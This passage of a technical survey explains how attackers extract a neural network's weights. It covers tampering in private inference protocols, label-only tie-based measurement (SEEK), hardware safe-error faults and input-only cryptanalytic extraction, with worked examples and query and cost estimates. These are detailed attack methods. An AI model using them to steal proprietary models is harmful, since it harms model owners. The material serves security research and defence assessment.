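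The lower end of the range depends on what counts as the best black-box attack. On the two networks with one hidden layer, an older attack by Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues used at most half as many queries. But its largest error in a weight was about 0.3, which is far too large for this purpose.

The advantage is greatest on the small networks with two or more hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues explain that about half the neurons in a hidden layer output zero for any given input, which hides the weights leading out of them, so their attack has to find and combine several partial solutions. A client that can use PASS or inject its own values does not have this problem.

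Comparing only the number of queries also understates the difference in effort. Carlini and colleagues' method for finding the sign of each neuron's weights takes exponential work in the general case, although the number of queries grows only linearly. The masking attack needs no separate step for signs because PASS preserves the sign of each pre-activation.

The difference in accuracy matters less. Srinivasan and colleagues stress that their attack extracts the weights perfectly, while the black-box attack only approximates them. But the largest weight error that Carlini and colleagues report for any of these networks is about 7 in a billion, which would make no difference to most attackers.

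Srinivasan and colleagues say the cost of their attack depends on the number of parameters, not layers. They tested it on networks "100x deeper and with 60x the parameters". If the parameter figure refers to the largest network in the table, it means about 6 million parameters. The depth figure is hard to reconcile with Chen and Fan's comparison, which gives a maximum depth of 10 for the Muse attack and 4 for Carlini and colleagues' attack. The algebra sets no limit on depth, although rounding errors can accumulate over many layers.

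Srinivasan and colleagues have also released scripts for the attack with their protocol's code, so an attacker doesn't have to work out the method from scratch.

### What this means for a large classifier

ResNet-18 gives an idea of how long the attack would take on a realistic model. The standard version has 1,000 classes, but it averages its last channels into 512 numbers before the output layer, so the rank is at most 512. Recovering the roughly 11.2 million parameters before that point would take at least 21,800 queries, and the output layer would take another 513. At 2.9 seconds per query, the speed Yu and colleagues measured for private inference on this model, a single client would need about 18 hours. This is a best case for the attacker because it assumes perfect grouping and ignores rounding and the extra queries for skip connections.

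The attack takes many more queries when the model has fewer outputs. If a hospital used the same architecture to sort images into five grades of disease, each query would give at most five equations, so the client would need about 2.2 million queries, or 75 days at the same speed. A hospital that counts queries could easily notice that many from one clinic, whereas it might mistake 22,000 for normal use in a busy year.

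## Recovering the weights when the service returns only a class label

A service that returns only a class label gives the client no equations to solve. Chen and Fan showed that a malicious client can still recover the weights by running a long series of yes-or-no tests. Their attack, SEEK (Safe-Error Extraction), starts from a tie between two classes. The client then makes a change to one hidden value that has no effect below a certain size, and checks whether the tie still holds. The client measures the hidden value by varying the size of the change, and works out the weights once it has measured enough hidden values.

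### Setting up a tie

In a label-only protocol, the joint step that finds the largest logit also works on shares, so the client can shift the logits the same way it shifts the hidden values.

In the small network from the first section, the input (0.925, 1.1375) gives pre-activations of 3.2 and −1.5. The ReLU turns them into 3.2 and 0, and the logits are 2.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The client sees only the label A. If it adds 8 to B's logit, the label changes to B, so the logits tie when the added amount is somewhere between 0 and 8. Adding 4 gives B, adding 2 gives A and adding 3 gives B. The client keeps halving the interval and converges on 2.4, where both logits are 2.2. After 23 halvings, the interval is about a millionth wide.

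A class-boundary point is a query (the picture together with all the shifts) at which two classes tie for the highest score. Chen and Fan use a more general form of the same bisection. The client draws two random shifts for a chosen layer, redraws them until they produce different labels, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint.

Once the client has a tie between the logits of A and B, it needs to check whether a further change has broken it. The client uses two queries, adding a very small number ε to A's logit in the first and to B's logit in the second, because a single query could return A both when the tie holds and when the change favours A. If the tie still holds, the first query returns A and the second returns B. If the change has moved the two logits apart by more than ε, both queries return the same label. The client can skip the second query if the first returns B, since this already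 shows that the tie is broken.

### Measuring one hidden value

The client finds the sign of a pre-activation by subtracting 1 before the ReLU. For the first neuron, this lowers the output from 3.2 to 2.2 and breaks the tie, so the pre-activation is positive. The second neuron outputs zero with or without the subtraction, so the tie remains and its pre-activation can't be positive.

To measure a positive value y, the client subtracts s before the ReLU and adds s after it. The result is

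ReLU(y − s) + s = max(y, s)

which equals y until s exceeds y. For y = 3.2 and s = 2, the ReLU receives 1.2 and lets it through, and adding 2 restores 3.2. For s = 5, the ReLU receives −1.8 and outputs zero, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3.2.

For a negative value, the client only adds s before the ReLU. The ReLU outputs zero until s is large enough to make the sum positive. With y = −1.5, s = 1 gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, while s = 2 gives 0.5, which passes through.

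| Pre-activation | Shift before the ReLU | Shift after | Value sent on | Logits A and B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −2 | +2 | 3.2 | 2.2 and 2.2 | holds |
| 3.2 | −5 | +5 | 5 | 4 and 0.4 | broken |
| −1.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 and 2.2 | holds |
| −1.5 | +2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.2 and 3.2 | broken |

The client learns only the last column, but that is enough for another bisection. It can infer from the first two rows that the first value lies between 2 and 5, so it tries 3.5 next and keeps halving the interval until it reaches 3.2. The same procedure gives 1.5 for the second neuron, so its pre-activation is −1.5.

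The precision depends on how strongly the hidden value affects the gap between the two tied logits. Suppose raising the value by 1 changes the gap by only 0.01, and ε is 0.001. The tie then appears to hold until s is 0.1 too large, and the client reads 3.3 instead of 3.2. To reduce this error, the client can lower ε, which requires a more accurate tie, or find a way to increase the hidden value's effect on the gap.

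### Safe-error attacks on hardware

Chen and Fan borrowed the principle from safe-error attacks, an older type of attack on smart cards and similar devices. The attacker disturbs a device during a calculation and learns a secret from whether the disturbance had any effect.

Some security researchers had suggested that devices check their results for faults before sending them. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) described an attack that this check does not prevent, because the attacker only needs to know whether the device still produces a correct answer.

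*The Montgomery Powering Ladder* (Joye and Yen, 2003) explains how an attacker can learn an encryption key by disturbing a calculation and checking whether the final answer is still correct. A device raises a number to a secret exponent by going through the exponent's bits. It squares its running result at every bit and also multiplies when the bit is 1. Timing or power consumption could reveal the extra multiplications, so designers added a dummy multiplication for each 0, whose result the device ignores. This protection made another attack easier, because an attacker who disturbs the multiplication for a given bit gets a wrong final answer if the bit is 1 and a correct answer if it is 0.

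*Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks stored on microcontrollers. The attacker uses a laser to force one bit of a weight to 1 as the chip reads it. If the output changes, the bit was 0. In simulations on a convolutional network, the attack recovered at least 90% of the weights' most significant bits with about 1,500 crafted inputs.

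The choice of input matters because a fault can change a weight without changing the visible output, and the attacker would then mistake a 0 for a 1. SEEK uses the tie to reduce this risk, because even a small change to the logits shows up in one of the two test queries. Its client also controls the exact size of each disturbance, so it can measure an entire number, including its decimals, whereas a laser fault reveals a single bit.

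### From hidden values to weights

With enough measured inputs and outputs of a linear layer, the client could solve for its weights. Chen and Fan simplify the problem by using ERASE on the preceding layer, which lets the client choose the target layer's input.

Suppose the client erases the preceding layer, injects nothing, and measures a pre-activation of 0.4 in the target layer. That is the neuron's bias. It then injects 2 at one position and measures −0.8. The weight from that position is

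(−0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.6

and the client has found its sign along with its size. It repeats this for every neuron in the layer and every input position.

Injecting a different value changes the logits, so the client has to set up a new tie for each value. It can then use that tie to measure every neuron in the target layer. For a convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, 65 ties are enough to measure all 64 biases and 36,864 weights. Almost all the queries therefore go into measuring rather than setting up ties.

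A larger injected value gives a more accurate weight, because the client divides the measurement error by it. Chen and Fan set the injected value to half the square root of the number of weights per neuron, which gives 12 for this layer. Neurons with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so this rule probably keeps the measured values similar in size throughout the network.

### Max-pooling and repeated patterns

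To measure one value in a max-pooling group, the client again has to push the others far below zero. The groups can also overlap. If one group covers positions 1 to 3 and the next covers positions 3 to 5, a value of 3.2 at position 3 makes both groups output 3.2 once the client has pushed all the other values down.

The client can still subtract s from the value before pooling, but it must then add s to both outputs. If it corrected only one, the other would fall to 3.2 − s and probably break the tie immediately. In ResNet-18, where the groups are 3 × 3 and overlap, one value can appear in up to four outputs. The client must also push the other values down before it sets up the tie, since pushing them down changes the logits.

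Convolutional layers make the measurements more accurate, because the client can measure many copies of a value at once. Take the one-dimensional filter (2, −1, 3) from the previous section. If the client injects

(0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

the pre-activations are

(3, −1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 3, −1, 2)

Each weight appears three times. To measure a weight, the client applies the same shifts to all three copies, so that they pass their limit together and have a larger combined effect on the logits. The injected values are one filter width apart, so no neuron receives two of them.

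On a 56 × 56 grid with 3 × 3 filters, this pattern gives more than 300 copies of each weight. In the earlier example, where one value barely affected the logits, 300 copies with the same effect would reduce the error from 0.1 to about 0.0003. The reduction is larger for biases, because all 3,136 positions in an output channel equal that channel's bias when the client injects nothing.

### The last layer

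This method doesn't work on the output layer because no ReLU follows it. Instead, the client can compare the layer's logits with one another by looking for the shifts that make them tie.

In the small network, erasing the hidden layer leaves logits equal to the biases, −1 for A and 3 for B. The client finds a tie when it adds 4 to A's logit, so B's bias must be 4 higher than A's. It then injects 1 at the first hidden neuron, which changes the logits to 0 and 2. The client now finds the tie when it adds 2 to A's logit instead of 4, so the neuron's weight for A must be 2 higher than its weight for B.

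The true weights are 1 and −1, but an attacker who sees only labels cannot distinguish them from 10 and 8. Adding 9 to both weights raises both logits by the same amount, whatever the neuron's output, so the predicted class never changes.

The client can therefore determine the weights leaving each hidden neuron only up to a constant added to all of them, and the biases only up to another constant. For ResNet-18's output layer, which has 513,000 weights and biases, the client can't determine 513 such constants. Chen and Fan call SEEK's goal "exact extraction", but the term has to allow for this exception.

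The missing constants do not affect a copy's predictions or probabilities. A client that has completed this attack can calculate the probabilities on its own computer, even if the provider returns only labels to keep the model's confidence private.

### Why depth does not compound the errors

To attack a service that returns logits, the client has to know or measure how the later layers affect them. SEEK doesn't require this, because the client only checks whether a change reaches the logits, without calculating how large the effect should be. ERASE still cuts off the earlier layers, so the client can recover the layers in any order.

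Chen and Fan considered a more direct method, having the client shift hidden values and map all the class-boundary points. They rejected it because the logits depend on the shifts in a very complicated way when the target layer is far from the output. In SEEK, the shifts cancel before they reach the next layer, so the rest of the network behaves exactly as it did at the tie. The first shift that fails to cancel reveals the hidden value, regardless of how many layers follow.

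An error in one layer's weights therefore doesn't affect the measurements in another. Within a layer, each weight depends only on its own measurement and the neuron's bias. Small errors can still add up in the finished copy's predictions, because it runs all the layers together.

This independence also allows several clients to share the work.

### Results on ResNet-18

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories. SEEK used an average of 45.8 queries per parameter and recovered the weights with a mean relative error of 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ (about 0.004%) and the biases with a mean relative error of 6.68 × 10⁻⁶.

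The number of queries is roughly what bisection would require. At two queries per test, 45.8 queries allow about 23 tests. If the client uses one test to find the sign, the other 22 can narrow the possible range by a factor of about four million.

Chen and Fan's comparison of attacks lists an older label-only method by Tramèr and colleagues that needed 20 to 50 queries per parameter for single-layer models. SEEK needs about as many per parameter for an 18-layer network, because its client can treat each layer separately.

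Weight errors tended to increase towards the output, except in the final layer. Chen and Fan attribute this to cases where a hidden value affects both tied logits almost equally. If the second neuron in the small network had weights of 3 for both A and B, opening its ReLU would raise both logits equally and the tie would hold. The client can avoid the problem by repeating the measurement from a different tie, such as one between another pair of classes. The errors may also be partly due to the grids shrinking towards the output, where a 7 × 7 grid has room for fewer than ten copies of each weight.

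The experiment ran in the machine-learning library PyTorch, not in a live private inference protocol. That should make little difference to the number of queries, because changing a share has the same effect on a hidden value as adding the shift directly. The accuracy is less certain, because private inference protocols generally store numbers with a fixed number of binary places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that values can silently wrap around when they exceed the available range.

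With 12 binary places, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. Even after dividing by an injected value of 12, the client could be wrong by 0.00002, which is 0.1% of a weight of 0.02. That is more than 20 times the average error in the PyTorch test. The client could reduce the error by injecting larger values, as long as they stayed within the range.

### What 536 million queries would involve

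Recovering 11.7 million parameters at 45.8 queries each takes about 536 million queries. Hiding the logits doesn't protect the weights in principle, but extraction then takes roughly 24,000 times as many queries as in the best case for a service that returns all 1,000 logits.

At 2.9 seconds per query, the speed used for the estimate in the previous section, the attack would take a single client 49 years of uninterrupted work. Other protocols are slower. The one in *Jaguar* (2026), which is of the same type as GAZELLE, takes 7.9 seconds and transfers 315 MiB (about 330 million bytes) per query on a local network, according to Wizwand's benchmark listing *Private Inference on ResNet18*. At that speed, the attack would take 134 years and transfer about 177 petabytes. The transfer alone would take 45 years over a connection of one gigabit per second.

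Faster protocols also speed up the attack. *Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the semi-honest protocols that Chen and Fan name as vulnerable. Wizwand lists it at 22.2 seconds per query for the same model, and at that speed the attack would take 377 years. Switching from Cheetah to Jaguar cuts that time by nearly two-thirds, assuming both let the client make the same shifts.

Dividing the work among 1,000 clients would reduce the 49 years to 18 days, but the server would have to answer about 345 queries per second throughout. At a tenth of a cent per query, the attack would cost $536,000. Most providers would notice that much traffic, and few attackers would pay that much for a ResNet-18, since trained versions are available for free.

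Unlike with logits, having fewer classes offers no further protection. Each test uses only two classes, so an attacker needs about as many queries per parameter for a service that sorts images into five grades as for one with a thousand categories.

The number of queries needed depends on how many parameters are secret. Many companies take a public network and retrain only its last layer for their own use. Hector and colleagues describe an earlier hardware attack by Breier and colleagues that assumed this situation. If a hospital retrained the last layer of ResNet-18 to sort a disease into five grades, only 2,565 parameters would be secret. At the average rate for the whole network, a client would need about 117,000 queries to recover all of them except the additive constants. That would take about four days at 2.9 seconds per query.

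## Extraction by choosing inputs alone

An ordinary customer of a web service can only choose inputs and read the answers. The customer can't shift hidden values, so the model's own weights and biases determine which ones the ReLUs let through. But the customer can change the input until a neuron switches on or off, and the way the answer changes at that point reveals the neuron's weights. So far, researchers have completed this attack only on networks much smaller than the largest one extracted by tampering.

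### What changes when a neuron switches

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The gradient of f lists how fast the output changes as each input increases. A neuron contributes to the gradient only when it is on. Its contribution is its input weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, which is 3 · (1, −2) = (3, −6) for the first neuron and −1 · (1, 1) = (−1, −1) for the second.

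| First neuron | Second neuron | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0) |
| off | on | (−1, −1) |
| on | off | (3, −6) |
| on | on | (2, −7) |

Switching the first neuron on changes the gradient by (3, −6), whether the second neuron is on or off. The second neuron contributes the same amount before and after the switch, so its contribution cancels when the two gradients are subtracted.

This holds for any number of neurons. A network with one hidden layer computes

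f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

and its gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on. If the input crosses the threshold of neuron j and no other, one term enters or leaves the sum, so the gradient changes by aⱼwⱼ. In a deeper network, the later layers act as a linear function close to the crossing. The number aⱼ then stands for the neuron's total effect on the output through those layers, but it is still a single number that multiplies all of the neuron's weights.

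A threshold point of a neuron is an input at which its pre-activation is exactly zero. The first neuron's threshold points form the line x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2020 attack most later work builds on, say that the only assumption they could not relax is that the activation function is piecewise linear. The attack finds threshold points by looking for sudden changes in the gradient, which a smooth activation function does not produce.

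### Finding threshold points

The attacker picks a line through the input space and looks for places where the output changes slope. Suppose they fix x₂ = 1 and vary x₁ = t. Near t = 0, the output is −1 and falls by 1 per unit of t. Near t = 3, it is 2 and rises by 2 per unit. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron must have switched in between.

The attacker could locate the switch by bisection, which takes about one query for each extra binary digit of precision. Carlini and colleagues use a faster method, which calculates where the two straight pieces meet. The pieces here are −1 − t and 2t − 4, which meet at t = 1, where both equal −2. The attacker queries (1, 1) and gets −2, which confirms that the output follows these two pieces and bends at (1, 1). If the result had been different, more than one neuron would have switched between the two starting points, and the attacker would have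 divided the interval and tried again.

The shortcut can also give a false result. If the search starts from t = −3, where the output is flat at zero, and t = 3, the two pieces meet at t = 2 with a predicted value of 0. The true output there is also 0, but no neuron switches at that point. This happens because the two neurons, which switch at t = −1 and t = 1, bend the output in opposite directions. Carlini and colleagues found such cases rare in practice, and an attacker can catch them by checking whether the slope differs on the two sides of the point.

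### From a threshold point to a signature

At the threshold point (1, 1) the output is −2. The attacker now takes a small step in some direction, takes the same step backwards, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. Everything linear cancels, including the second neuron. The first neuron is on for only one of the two steps, so the result is 3 times the size of the change in its pre-activation. With steps of 0.1:

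| Direction | Output after the step | Output after the reverse step | Sum minus 2 · (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1.8 | −1.9 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | −2.1 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | −2.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |

Dividing by 0.1 gives 3 and 6 for the sizes of the two weights. If the weights had the same sign, the two effects would add up to 0.9 in the third row, but the result there is 0.3, so they have opposite signs. The weights are therefore proportional to (3, −6). Since the pre-activation is zero at (1, 1), the bias on the same scale is 3.

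This is the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to a common factor. The true weights are (1, −2) and the true bias is 1, so the factor here is 3. An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent model doesn't need the factor's size but does need its sign, which the measurements don't reveal.

For a network with 784 inputs, measuring each threshold point takes 2 · 784 queries for the sizes, 2 · 783 to compare signs and one for the point itself, a total of 3,135. The 602,000 queries that Carlini and colleagues used on their 784-32-1 network are enough for at most 192 such measurements, or about six per hidden neuron. The attacker needs several per neuron because it can't choose which neuron's threshold a random line will cross.

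An attack that only chooses inputs also can't choose which layer it measures. In a deep network, a bend in the output may come from any hidden neuron. To find the first-layer neurons, Carlini and colleagues measure many threshold points and look for signatures that recur. Two threshold points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to a constant factor, while points of deeper neurons usually give unrelated results.

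### Why the sign is missing

For any number t,

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

Setting t = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and multiplying by 3 gives

3 ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) = 3 ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3

The neuron on the right has the opposite weights and bias, so it has the same threshold points as the original. The leftover term 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3 is linear, so it cancels in the table above. The attacker therefore can't determine from measurements at a threshold point which of the two neurons the network contains.

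The choice of sign still affects the copy. A neuron with the wrong sign is on where the original is off, and the network has no direct connection from input to output that could make up the linear difference between the two.

If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can often determine the sign by changing one pre-activation and leaving the others alone. In the example, a step of (0.1, −0.1) doesn't change x₁ + x₂, so it affects only the first neuron. From (1, 1), this step raises the output from −2 to −1.1, while the reverse step leaves it at −2, so the neuron must be off at (0.9, 1.1). The signature (3, −6) with bias 3 correctly gives a negative value there, −0.9, so its sign is right.

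This method often fails in deeper layers because isolating one neuron may require giving its layer a negative input, which the preceding ReLU never produces. The method also fails when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, which Carlini and colleagues say is true of almost all interesting networks.

### From exhaustive search to polynomial time

For those networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer, testing each on a set of threshold points of a single neuron in the next layer. If the signs are right, some set of weights and a bias will make that neuron's pre-activation zero at all of these points, but almost certainly none will if the signs are wrong. Each additional neuron in the layer doubles the computation. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, 32 have about 4.3 billion, and 128 have about 3 × 10³⁸.

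In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with a polynomial-time test known as the neuron wiggle. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Starting from a threshold point, the attacker moves the layer's input in the direction of the neuron's weights, which changes that neuron's pre-activation the most for a step of that length. The attacker then takes the opposite step from the same point. The neuron adds to the change in output only on the side where it is on, so the larger change usually marks that side.

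In the example, the step is (0.1, −0.2). Moving forwards from (1, 1) changes the output by 1.6, and moving backwards changes it by −0.1. The neuron is on in the forward direction, which again confirms the sign of (3, −6).

The test can give the wrong answer if the other neurons push the output the opposite way and outweigh the target. The attacker therefore repeats it at many threshold points and takes a majority vote. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 votes per neuron and expected more votes to correct any remaining errors. Foerster and colleagues found that using more than about 15 to 25 hardly helped. Some neurons have weights so close to those of their neighbours that no step isolates them, so the vote stays uncertain however often the attacker repeats the test.

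Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, resolved these uncertain cases by adding a second test that handles the whole layer at once. The attacker measures the gradient at one input and works out which neurons must have contributed to it. At (0, 1), for instance, the gradient is (−1, −1). With signatures (3, −6) and (1, 1), the attacker looks for multiples p and q such that

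- 3p + q = −1
- −6p + q = −1

The solution is p = 0 and q = −1, so the first neuron is off and the second is on. The signatures predict pre-activations of −3 and 1 at this input, so both signs are right.

In deeper layers, the gradient usually supplies too few independent equations to solve for all the neurons. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by using the most confident votes from the wiggle to identify neurons that are off. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combined method got every sign right. This test assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the preceding layers exactly.

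### Removing the layer

Once the attacker has the signatures and signs of the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, which it can attack in the same way. It repeats this for each hidden layer and then finds the output layer by solving linear equations, for which it can reuse earlier queries.

In the example, the copy's hidden neurons compute ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Fitting the output layer gives weights of 1 and −1, while the original's are 3 and −1, but the two networks give the same output on every input.

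The order in which layers are recovered matters more here than in the tampering attacks, where the client can use ERASE. An attacker who only submits inputs must know every earlier layer to work out what the target layer received, so errors in those layers carry over into the estimate of the target layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which can prevent them from recovering the third. They used the partial copy to predict more threshold points for each neuron, corrected the positions of those points with new queries, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

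### When masking works against the attacker

When an attacker can only choose inputs, the network's ReLUs mask the weights the attacker needs, whereas in a private inference protocol the client decides which values to mask.

Suppose the two hidden neurons of the example feed a neuron in a second layer with pre-activation

ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2

At the threshold point (0, 2), the first hidden neuron is off. Its output stays at zero for small steps around this point, so the attacker can't use them to measure the weight that leads from it. The tampering client would use PASS on that neuron. An attacker who can only choose inputs has to find another threshold point of the same second-layer neuron, one where the first hidden neuron is on.

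The attack can reach the region where the first hidden neuron is on by following the threshold points. While that neuron is off, these points lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The neuron switches on at (1, 1), where the line bends to become 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. A measurement beyond the bend reveals both weights.

In a wider network, each signature may be missing about half its entries, so the attacker has to combine several incomplete signatures. For example, a neuron might have weights (2, −1, 4, 3) on its inputs from four neurons in the preceding layer. The attacker doesn't know in advance which measurements belong to this neuron, and each measurement is scaled by its own unknown factor.

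| Threshold point | Partial signature | Shared entries compared with the first point |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, −2, 8, ?) | |
| Second | (−2, 1, ?, −3) | 4/−2 = −2 and −2/1 = −2 |
| Third | (6, 1, ?, 5) | 4/6 = 0.67 and −2/1 = −2 |

The entries shared by the first and second signatures all differ by a factor of −2, so the two points probably belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second signature by −2 gives (4, −2, ?, 6), and merging this with the first gives (4, −2, 8, 6), which is twice the true weights. The third point belongs to a different neuron because its two ratios disagree. If two signatures share only one entry, some factor always fits, so the attacker needs more than one shared entry to tell neurons apart. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that TraintoDefend, a defence that trains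 neurons to have similar weights, caused errors at this grouping stage.

Some entries stay missing because the neuron that would reveal them is never on at the target neuron's threshold points, even though both neurons are on for other inputs. Ito and colleagues call these weights unreachable, which is a separate problem from neurons that never switch. They recover them from threshold points in the following layer, where the missing weight still affects the result.

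### Why depth was difficult

Masking in earlier layers can also leave the attacker with too few equations. Suppose three neurons are on in the layer just before the target, but only two are on in the layer before that. The three outputs can then vary in only two independent ways, so the attacker has at most two equations for three weights. A narrow layer limits a tampering client in the same way, but here the narrow point depends on the input, and each additional layer makes one more likely.

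Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues measured the effect on a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. In the fourth layer, only about 6% of threshold points gave enough equations for a unique answer. The original attack accepted the other solutions too, and most of them were wrong. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues instead kept every possible solution for each point and looked for solutions that two points share. This let them use at least 90% of the points on the target layer.

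They also corrected the assumption that threshold points of deeper neurons never give matching signatures. Two points of the same deeper neuron can match if the same neurons are on in all the layers between, because those layers then act as the same linear function at both points. The attacker would mistake the result for a neuron in the target layer. One way to detect this is to follow the threshold points as before. If they bend where no known neuron switches, the bend must come from a layer the attacker hasn't yet recovered, so the neuron is deeper than that layer.

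These false matches are mainly a problem in narrow networks. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, an attack on the fourth layer produced 189 groups of more than two matching points, and only three came from the wrong layer. With that many neurons, two random points rarely activate the same ones. The difficulty in wide networks is instead the large amount of computation needed to compare so many points.

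### How large a network an attacker can extract from its outputs

The attack by Carlini and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers as an input, and receives the complete output. It also assumes that the service calculates in 64-bit floating point. Most later attacks keep these assumptions. Many real services don't meet them, since a service may accept only valid image files or round its answers.

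Under these conditions, Carlini and colleagues extracted their largest network, which had only one hidden layer, in under an hour. Their deeper networks were much smaller. Foerster and colleagues then tried the attack on models trained for standard tasks. They extracted a 16,721-parameter model with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, in 98 minutes. Finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time on their larger models, so finding signatures, which earlier researchers had considered the easy step, was now the slow part.

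Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues were the first to carry out a polynomial-time attack from start to finish. They extracted almost all the weights of two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on MNIST and one on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. Earlier attacks had barely got past the third layer. In one attempt, Foerster and colleagues spent more than 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons without recovering the fourth layer.

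These networks are deep but very narrow. The MNIST network has 6,728 weights, of which 6,272 are in the first layer and only 448 connect one hidden layer to another. By contrast, Chen and Fan extracted 11.7 million parameters from ResNet-18 by tampering.

The larger network sizes reported in this literature often apply to only one step of the attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered signs for a network with 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker already had the signatures, which no one could obtain at the time because the existing method failed in the deeper layers. Before relying on such a figure, an assessor should check whether the experiment used anything other than the service's answers.

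### Convolutional networks

The same attack applies to convolutional networks. Since a filter's weights recur at every position, the attacker can combine measurements from different places.

Max-pooling adds a second kind of bend, because the output also changes slope when two values in a group tie for the largest. For example, the one-dimensional filter (2, −1, 3) from the section on logits, applied at two neighbouring positions in the same group, has weights (2, −1, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −1, 3, 0) on the five inputs. At a tie, the attacker measures a multiple of their difference, (2, −3, 4, −3, 0). An attacker who knows that the two sets of weights are shifted copies of one filter can recover the filter from left to right. The first weight is 2, the second is 2 − 3 = −1 and the third is −1 + 4 = 3. The bias cancels in the difference, so the attacker needs an ordinary threshold point to find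 it.

Earlier attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, including the filter size. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker can work out the architecture from the signatures. An ordinary threshold point gives non-zero weights only where the filter touches the input, which shows the filter's size. Comparing several signatures shows how far the filter moves at each step, and the ties show the size of the pooling groups. The attack recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, both from raw outputs and from labels alone, with few additional queries.

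Keeping the architecture secret therefore adds little protection against an attacker who can already recover signatures. However, the method as described covers chains of convolution, ReLU and pooling followed by fully connected layers, without the skip connections that ResNet-18 has.

### When the service returns only labels

A customer who receives only labels can't measure the gradient of the output, but can find the boundary between two classes by bisection and measure the boundary's direction. The boundary bends wherever it crosses a neuron's threshold.

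Suppose a service predicts class A when f(x), from the first example, is above −2, and class B otherwise. The boundary passes through (1, 1). It follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 where the first neuron is off, and 2x₁ − 7x₂ = −5 where the neuron is on. The attacker can measure the direction perpendicular to each piece, which is a multiple of (1, 1) where the neuron is off and of (2, −7) where it is on. With logits, the attacker could subtract one gradient from the other to get (3, −6), but it can't do this with labels because it can't learn the gradients' lengths from them.

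The attacker knows only that (1, 1) is a threshold point of some neuron. If it finds a second bend caused by the same neuron, say at (3, 2) on the boundary with a third class, it can compute the line through both points, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, whose coefficients are the neuron's signature. When the network has more than two inputs, each bend supplies more information than a single point, but the attacker still must combine several bends for each neuron.

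Recovering the signs was again the hardest step. At the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and other colleagues presented a polynomial-time method that walks along the class boundary in both directions from a bend and checks on which side a later neuron switches sooner. That should be the side where the target neuron is on. The method needs between 100 and 1,000 bends per neuron, and each walk takes many queries. In their tests on trained models, they read the bends from the network's internal values instead of finding them through queries.

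Ito and colleagues determine signs from bends the attacker has already collected, usually without further queries. Their method works because the boundary's direction includes the neuron's weights only on the side where the neuron is on. In the example, (2, −7) is 3 · (1, −2) − (1, 1), while (1, 1) comes from the other neuron alone. The signature (1, −2) has a cosine of 0.98 with (2, −7) and −0.32 with (1, 1). One bend is rarely this clear in a large network, so the attacker corrects for directions that many neurons share, then compares the typical size of the cosines on the two sides over about 50 bends.

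They tested this on an MNIST model with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Given the exact signatures and earlier layers, their method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five. The walking method found 337 using the same bends, though its designers had not expected 50 bends to be enough.

The complete attack worked without such help on smaller networks, each with 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 16 neurons. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

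| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

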